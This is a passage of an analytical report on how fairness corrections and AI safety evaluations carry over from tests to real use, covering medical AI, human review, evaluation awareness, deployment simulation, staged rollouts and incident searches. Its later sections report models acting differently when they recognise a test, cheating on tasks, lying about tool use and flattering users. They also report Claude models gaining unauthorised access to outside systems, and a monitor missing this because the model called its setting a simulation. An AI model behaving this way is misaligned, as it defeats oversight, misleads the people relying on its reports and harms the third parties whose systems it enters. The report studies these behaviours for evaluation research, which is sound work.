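| | Sick men missed | Sick women missed before correction | Sick women missed after correction | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10% | 17.5% | 10% | 7.5 points | 0 |
| Hospital B | 17.5% | 17.5% | 10% | 0 | 7.5 points |

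The correction closes the gap at Hospital A but creates one of the same size at Hospital B. Women at Hospital B benefit from fewer missed cases but get more false alarms, and men there do not benefit. The program makes the same errors on the same kinds of patient in both hospitals, and only the mix of patients differs.

Doctors call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically catches a smaller share of the sick where it is rarer. This happens because the severity of illness among the sick also differs. If Hospital B had twice as many sick patients but the same mix of severity, the miss rates would stay the same. A hospital that records severity can predict the new gap by reweighting for its own case mix, as the transport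 formula does.

### Corrected models at new sites

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found that a fairness correction did not carry over between wards of a single hospital. Their model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They developed it with data on 17,641 patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 patients from cardiac units. Before correction, its accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points between age groups in both types of unit. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates by age cut this gap to 0.8 points in the general units but widened it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

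Before correction, the model performed relatively poorly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. A correction that favoured this group would have helped in the general units but increased the group's existing advantage in the cardiac units, which may explain part of the result.

A model can also appear fair without any correction and prove unfair elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues' skin-disease model, trained on American patients, had an accuracy gap of 1.05 points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of conditions, and the photographs also differed. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that a fairness correction made at the original site can be proven to carry over mainly when the populations differ only in demographics such as age and sex.

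In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested corrections on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnostic task, the groups to protect, the correction method and the training settings. They then tested the models on five other datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. On the Boston data, standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several corrections closed such gaps with little loss of accuracy.

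A model's accuracy in Boston predicted its accuracy elsewhere well, but its fairness in Boston often did not predict its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and group. The correlation was 0.98 for one combination (fluid around the lungs, by age) and −0.50 for another (collapsed lung, by sex and race). It was negative in five of the 16 and weakly positive in three more. So in half the combinations, a buyer who chose the fairest model in Boston would have gained little fairness at a new site or ended up with a less fair model than average.

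DANN was the correction that transferred best. It trains a model so that a second program cannot predict a patient's group from the model's internal representation of the image. Disease models often encode age, sex and race even when they aren't trained to, and in Boston the models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger fairness gaps. Choosing the model that encoded the least of it also gave better fairness at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A plausible explanation is that models use a patient's group as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the shortcut works differently in each hospital.

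Yang and colleagues tested this in 42 combinations of dataset, task and group, and report p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷. Forty-two comparisons could not produce p-values that small, so they probably reflect how many times the researchers resampled their data. The combinations come from only five outside datasets, only one of which records race. The evidence that DANN helps is decent for these datasets but weak for other hospitals, especially for fairness across racial groups.

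Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that erasing all information about a patient's group is the wrong goal. Suppose 20% of old patients and 5% of young ones have a disease. A program whose internal representation looks the same for old and young will flag the same share of each, so its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. They propose making the representations alike only among people with the same true diagnosis. This equalises miss rates and false-alarm rates between the groups, and the rates stay equal if the disease becomes more or less common.

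On one set of tabular data, erasing group information widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31, while matching within each outcome narrowed it to 0.03. But on two chest X-ray tasks, both methods narrowed the gap. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier methods helped because they failed to erase more than the excess group information. If so, their argument is compatible with DANN's success. They simulated the differences in prevalence by removing patients from existing datasets, so they didn't test transfer between real hospitals. Their guarantee also would not hold at Hospital B, because it requires that sick people in each group look the same in both places.

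### Recent studies and small groups

Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more methods and some outside tests, with mixed results. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) reports that an existing correction, FairCLIP, improved measures of racial fairness by 34% when its training and test X-rays came from the same collection. The improvement was only 14% when the model learned from another hospital's X-rays and then adapted to the new site with a tenth of the local labelled data. The paper's new method kept an improvement of 32% in the same situation, but its developers ran the comparison. *FairGen* (2026), which generates synthetic medical images, reports trade-offs between fairness measures on three outside cohorts, rather than improvement on all of them. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports that existing ways of changing the training data to help particular groups of patients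 were not effective across two intensive-care datasets.

A method for correcting a model may carry over between institutions better than the corrected model does. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes one approach that lowered miss rates in subgroups by 11.3% in one hospital cohort and by 6.3%, little more than half as much, in another.

Small groups make many of these results hard to interpret. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, researchers repeated one correction with five random seeds. It narrowed the gap between age groups three times, widened it once and left it unchanged once. When chance can change the result this much within one dataset, a different result at a second hospital may not mean that the hospitals differ. *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection*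 reports an outside test with 68 African American patients, of whom three (4.4%) had cancer. The uncorrected model's score for telling sick from healthy in this group had a 95% interval from 0.27 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the test could hardly show whether a correction had improved it.

Sometimes fairness can't be measured at the new site. *Test-fairness deep learning with influence score* reports only accuracy for its outside test, because the Brazilian dataset it used there had no group labels that fitted the paper's definition of fairness.

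Few developers test a fairness correction outside the setting where they developed it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI for pregnancy scans. Researchers tested the AI on data from another centre in 27 studies and checked fairness between groups of mothers in 11. They never tested a fairness correction prospectively, on new patients as they arrived.

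### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) doubt an assumption made so far in this report, that "fair" means the same thing in every hospital. They call the mistake of reusing a tool designed for one social context in another, where it may mislead or harm people, the "portability trap". Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and decisions about loans, jobs and bail look similar when represented as data, so a developer can attach the same "fairness" module to all three.

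Errors have different consequences in different institutions. An employer who wrongly shortlists a weak candidate wastes an interview, while a court that wrongly rates a defendant as high risk may keep an innocent person in jail. Selbst and colleagues argue that even two courts using a tool for the same purpose can have different concerns about fairness. Adapting the model to local data doesn't solve this problem, because the court can't tell from the data which error rates it should equalise across groups.

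The people who use a tool also change its effects. Suppose a risk tool recommends jailing 20% of the defendants who would have turned up for trial, in each of two groups. In a court where the judge follows every recommendation, the two groups are jailed at equal rates. If a judge in another court rejects half of these recommendations for one group and a quarter for the other, 10% and 15% of such defendants go to jail. The developer's guarantee of equal rates still holds for the tool's recommendations, but not for that court's decisions. According to Selbst and colleagues, judges do vary in this way, and some may defer to the score while others may depart from it in biased ways or ignore it.

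### What a reviewer adds

A judge who defers to every score may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Such a judge counts as a reviewer but prevents no errors. Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing outputs that were right.

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

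*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*,

so review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *w*/(*c* + *w*). For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, the break-even point is an AI error rate of 3.2%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs when this reviewer works with a much better AI, or has so many cases that *c* falls to 20%.

| | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
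|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| More accurate AI | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| Overworked reviewer | 100 | 20 | 18 | 98 |

Review nearly halves the errors at the original hospital, more than doubles them with the better AI, and barely changes them when the reviewer is overworked. In practice, results with the better AI may be worse than the table shows, since a reviewer who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully. However, the table counts all errors equally. If the six errors the reviewer corrected were fatal doses and the 20 the reviewer introduced led only to unnecessary second scans, most hospitals would keep the reviewer.

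Expertise and authority also affect *c*. A reviewer who looks closely at 80% of cases and recognises 75% of the errors in them catches 60% of all errors. If the reviewer is a junior doctor who needs a senior colleague's approval to overrule the system, and gets it in time for only half of those errors, *c* falls to 30%. Two hospitals can therefore have the same review policy, with one getting half the benefit of the other.

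The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by the same team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

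Their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. AI agents search for papers, select them and extract the results. From 420 papers, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61), but again worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow the second comparison, because most experimenters didn't measure the AI alone. The extracted results may also contain errors, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

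Whether these results favour human review depends on what it replaces. For a clinic whose doctors start using AI, the relevant comparison is with the doctors alone, and the average result is encouraging. For a company that adds human reviewers to an automated system, the comparison is with the AI alone. If the AI is already better than the reviewers, the 2024 results suggest that adding them will, on average, make performance worse. But the experiments measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and people worked with the AI in many ways besides checking its output, so the results are weak evidence about a reviewer whose only job is to stop dangerous outputs.

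Results also differ greatly between experiments. In the update, about 93% of the variation in measured effects reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is sampling error. The intervals above are for averages, so a prediction interval for one hospital would be wider. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its answers and when people and AI divided up the task, and smaller gains among online crowdworkers. These patterns could help a hospital guess what effect to expect, but the experiments differ in many ways at once, and the researchers treat the patterns as hypotheses to test.

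### General or local validation

Given results like these, researchers disagree about what a hospital should ask for. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of fairness corrections, argues for external validation, a held-out test on data from other institutions. This can show whether a correction still works with other patients, scanners or working practices before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require such tests for clinical AI and relied on the developer's own assessment.

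Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, thinks the demand for models that work everywhere is partly misplaced. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he accepts that demand for models based purely on biology. But a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital depends on how the hospital admits, treats and discharges them, and he would be suspicious if the same model worked in both Palo Alto and Mumbai. Requiring such a model to work everywhere can lead researchers to drop one that is useful locally, or to settle for one that is mediocre everywhere. He wants hospitals to share recipes for training and testing models, and to always test a model on their own patients, whether they bought or built it.

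The line between biology and operations is hard to draw. The skin-disease model's fairness gap grew twelvefold in Colombia, even though its inputs, photographs and basic facts about the patient, seem biological. Shah makes an exception for fairness, saying that every model should work for every racial and ethnic group. That is a reasonable goal, but Yang and colleagues found that fairness carried over less reliably than accuracy, so it may need local testing most.

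Local testing takes a lot of data and staff time, which makes it especially hard for small hospitals. To measure the gap in miss rates between two groups to within 5 percentage points, when the miss rates are around 15%, a hospital needs about 400 sick patients in each group. If 5% of patients have the disease and the smaller group makes up 10% of patients, the hospital needs X-rays from about 80,000 people. A hospital that examines 20,000 people a year would need four years, and by then the patients or the program may have changed. It would also need specialists to establish who had the disease and a statistician to interpret the results.

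Better statistical methods can reduce the number of labels an audit needs. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes an audit that combined 500 expert-labelled X-rays with 64,740 unlabelled ones. The unlabelled images cut the variance of the estimated gap in detection rates between men and women by 61%, about as much as labelling two and a half times as many images would. But the method helps least at small hospitals, where labels are scarcest, because they are short of unlabelled X-rays too.

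Local retraining has its own risks. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracks models that predicted complications after surgery in 1.7 million cases at US veterans' hospitals over 11 years. Fairness between groups changed over time, and updating the models to maintain their overall performance narrowed the gaps in some periods and widened them in others. A hospital that retrains its model therefore has to check each group again. If every hospital has its own version, a regulator also has to oversee hundreds of models instead of one.

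External validation requires less from each hospital, but someone still has to collect the data, and the institutions that share data may differ from the small hospitals that most need the results. A single outside test can also mislead. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, a model trained at one Boston hospital did well at another, but a model trained at the second did significantly worse at the first. If the researchers had tested in only one direction, their conclusion about the method would have depended on which hospital they trained the model at.

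A hospital can use both kinds of test, since they provide different information. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, found losses of up to 24% in specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) at outside sites. It calls for external validation and local testing before clinical use. External tests at many sites can show how much the effect varies and which groups are at risk, so that a small hospital can concentrate on those groups. Twenty sick patients are too few to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 17.5%, but they would probably be enough to detect a program that misses half of them. Several small hospitals with similar patients could also pool their cases, though pooling would hide any hospital where the program does unusually badly.

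Developers can also let each site set part of the correction. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes a method that estimates how common the outcome is in each group at the new site before choosing the thresholds. This takes less data than retraining the model. The method assumes that sick patients in each group look the same as those at the original site, so it would not have detected the difference in severity between Hospital A and Hospital B.

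## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

An X-ray program gives the same reading for an image whether it comes from a test set or a patient, but a language model may respond differently in a test because test requests often look like tests. For example, the files may be too tidy, or the story may contain one obvious temptation. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the result may not hold in ordinary use, even with the same users, tasks and language.

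Evaluation awareness can also make a useless mitigation look effective. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't, and it recognises 20% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. The developer then gives it safety training, which only raises the share of tests it recognises to 80%. The measured rate falls to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, an apparent reduction of 57%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in real use is 10% both before and after training. This is why it mattered that the models in the anti-scheming study recognised tests more often after training.

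### Recognising a test

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so or changing its behaviour.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Another is to count how often a test is mentioned in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also counted "metagaming", any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

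| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

For the reward-hacking tests, the measured rate of awareness could be 1%, 76% or 100%, depending on the method. Asking the model whether a transcript comes from a test shows only that the transcript contains enough clues, such as an exam-style question. It doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while answering, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Reading the model's reasoning misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of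 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

A third method works like the refusal-direction experiments, but uses the average difference between a model's activations on test-like and ordinary prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), shifting the activations of three open models in the test-like direction made them mention a test more often, though the size of the increase varied between models. This suggests that the internal difference at least partly causes the models to mention tests.

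Anthropic uses internal measurements in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the share of automated audits in which a judge decided that internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. This share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It doesn't measure how often a model recognised a test. It also doesn't show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving this out.

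Models from more than one company appear to recognise tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated. How often models show suspicion depends on the kind of test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous robot tasks and found signs of suspicion in 19% of single-exchange episodes, but in only 6% of episodes where the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

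### Acting differently because of it

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed awareness of being tested and in 39% of the others. This doesn't show that awareness made the model safer, because the most blatant hazards may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but then wrote that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with it.

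A better experiment changes only the model's information about whether it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
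| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The newer model cheats less whether or not the prompt announces a test, but the improvement looks more than twice as large when it does. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The size of the effect varies across other experiments. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a study by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. It also depended on which value the rule required the model to set aside, so a correction calculated for one kind of rule might not suit another. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work in which adding or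 removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Anthropic reports that awareness and reasoning about grading seemed to have only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8.

The effect can also differ between behaviours in the same model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested or monitored. The model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but its rates of deception and power seeking hardly changed. A test of refusals might therefore overstate that model's safety more than a test of deception would.

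Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

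Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to what the models thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, so some of the gap between them may come from differences in difficulty. But the study is a good reason not to assume that models always behave worse in real cases than in tests.

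### Replaying past conversations

One way to avoid the problem is to test a new model on conversations that real people have already had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method, which the company calls deployment simulation.

OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, with account details and identifying information removed. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discards the old model's reply. The unreleased candidate model writes a new one. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model checks each reply for the familiar kinds. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI runs the same grading model on its real conversations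 and compares the results with the forecast.

The prompts contain few signs of a test because they come from real users. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, sexual content, invented facts and lying about tool use. The table shows six of these rates per 100,000 replies.

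| | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all releases studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

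### How accurate the forecasts were

In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. The 92% is 12 correct predictions out of 13, and it covers only changes of at least a factor of 1.5 in the rates of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. If the 13 cases were independent, the true accuracy could be from about 64% to nearly 100%.

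The two methods differed on five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right on all five. Three of those cases concerned extremism in successive releases. The simulation did better on them because the existing test had recorded no extremist answers from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change in either direction.

Before release, nobody knows which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Across changes of any size in disallowed content, the simulation predicted the right direction for 20 of 27, and the existing test did so for 16. Williams and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall on the measure they had chosen in advance. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds,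 and the simulation came closer for eight of those. The method is therefore most useful for spotting large changes, although an error as large as the one for calculator hacking makes any single forecast hard to rely on.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a fairer test than the earlier ones because the researchers committed to them before looking at the results. They registered a first set in March 2026, but after GPT-5.4 came out, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April.

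To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation or from chance, because the users and the model were the same. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used for the simulation and the software used for live traffic, and they have since fixed it.

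### Rare failures, tools and public data

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a misbehaviour occurs at exactly that rate, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 200,000 replies will contain no cases of it. On a service with 100 million messages a day, it would happen 500 times a day. For the most severe harms, developers therefore still need tests that deliberately search for failures.

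Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, OpenAI gives that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services.

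Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a third model, GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with the basic simulation and 49.5% with all the additions, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A more capable model might notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed.

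Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could therefore get only a rough idea of a model's behaviour from public data. Auditors could also be given access to the company. Transluce, a research organisation, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI checking how well the company's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

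### Users who haven't met the new model

The people in the replayed conversations were talking to an older model and had learned what it was good at and what it refused. If the new model gives better medical advice, people will bring it more serious medical questions, and the old conversations will contain too few of those. The simulation also covers only one reply, so it misses what the user does next. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but a simulated user may not adapt as a real one would.

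In data from Williams and colleagues, the change in users' messages between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused smaller errors than the imperfect simulation did. But these models are similar and were released only a few months apart. The researchers warn against treating this result as evidence that the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do.

The same limit applies to mitigations. A developer could replay the same conversations with and without a new filter, but the published tests compare whole models, so they don't show how accurately this would predict the filter's effect. Replays would also miss how people react when the filter blocks them, which can only be observed in real use.

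### Staged rollouts and hold-backs

In a staged rollout, a company releases a model or mitigation to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad release, but the company can measure the release's effect only if it has a comparable group without it. Early users are often employees or volunteers, who may be more skilled or more forgiving than later users. A short first stage will also miss rare harms and harms that build up slowly. If 1 in 100,000 conversations goes wrong and the first group has 50,000 conversations a day, the company should expect one failure every two days, and may not notice it.

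A randomised hold-back gives a much clearer answer. The company turns on a mitigation, such as a filter, for nearly everyone but leaves it off for a random 1% of users. Both groups use the same model in the same weeks, so a difference in harm too large to be chance must come from the mitigation. A hold-back works best if the company assigns users rather than conversations, because otherwise someone whose request is blocked could open another conversation and find the filter off. Even then, a user in the unprotected group might pass a harmful answer to someone in the protected one, which would make the filter look less effective than it is.

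Measuring a filter's effect on a rare harm requires a large hold-back group. Suppose a filter halves the rate of a serious harm from 2 to 1 per 100,000 conversations. For an 80% chance of detecting this (with a two-sided 5% test), the company needs about 1.6 million conversations in the hold-back group. About 31 of them would end in serious harm, roughly 16 more than if the filter had been on. Most people would probably accept the extra cases if they were insults, but hardly anyone would if they involved help with weapons. The best method for measuring a mitigation is therefore hardest to use for the most serious harms.

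### Before-and-after comparisons and incident reports

Most companies switch a mitigation on for everybody and compare harm before and after, so any other change in the same period can distort the result. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Developers also tend to add a mitigation after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better even without it.

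A comparison group helps show how much of a fall in harm is due to a mitigation. Suppose harm falls from 40 to 20 per 100,000 in a country that gets the mitigation, and from 40 to 30 over the same period in a country that doesn't have it yet. If both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, the mitigation accounts for half of the fall in the first country.

OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents, then turned the observed failures into tests. It says that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is encouraging because it connects test scores to behaviour outside the tests. But OpenAI also improved the model's training and monitoring at about the same time, so the tests may account for only part of the improvement.

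Incident reports come from users, journalists, courts and companies' own staff. One well-documented report can prove that a harm is possible, and that a mitigation failed to prevent it at least once. It can't show how often this happens. The number of reports is roughly

uses × rate of harm × share of harms that someone reports,

and usually only the number of reports is public. Suppose reports double in the year after a company adds a safeguard. If use of the product has tripled, and press coverage has raised the share of harms reported from 5% to 10%, the rate of harm has actually fallen by two thirds. The opposite error is just as easy to make. Reports may fall because people have given up complaining.

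Some harms are never reported. A person who follows bad financial advice may not know it was bad, and someone who gets useful help with a crime has a strong reason not to report it. A mitigation that prevented only the harms people report would therefore look very effective in incident data.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, attributes the fault to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

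OpenAI reported at the time that its tests before release had generally looked good, and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The trial compared the two versions on real users, as a staged rollout should, but it measured approval. Flattery tends to raise approval, so a larger trial would have measured approval more precisely but still not tested for sycophancy.

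Withdrawing the ChatGPT update was itself a mitigation, and it allows a better before-and-after comparison than most. OpenAI released and withdrew the update within days, so a slow change in who was using ChatGPT can't explain both a rise and a fall in flattery. But complaints are a poor measure of flattery, because once the story was in the news, people looked for examples and posted them. Scoring random samples of conversations from before, during and after the update would be better. Replaying old conversations with the updated model could have revealed the flattery before release, but only if someone had scored the replies for it.

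It is much harder to say how much harm the withdrawal prevented. According to the forum post, GPT-4o appears to have been a major driver of psychotic episodes and suicides even after the withdrawal. Individual cases can show that a chatbot made things worse for somebody, but to estimate a rate we would also need to know how many vulnerable people used the model and how many of them would have had a crisis anyway. Among hundreds of millions of users, that second number is large. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. And since OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the withdrawal could remove only the harm that the update added to what the earlier version was already causing.

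### A search through 481 million transcripts

A company with good records can also search them for harms that nobody reported. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. The models were told they had no internet access, but in some tests a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

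The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

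Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is weak evidence that a search finds everything. If the four were a random sample of such incidents, the result would be consistent with a search that catches only 47% of them (at 95% confidence). They weren't a random sample, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first scan would also have missed any harm that left no sign of internet access.

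The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts also isn't useful, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for similar behaviour. A better denominator would be the number of tests in which a model had internet access by mistake and couldn't finish its task within the rules.

Automated monitors can miss the same things. One of Anthropic's monitors is a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. When Anthropic ran it on the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

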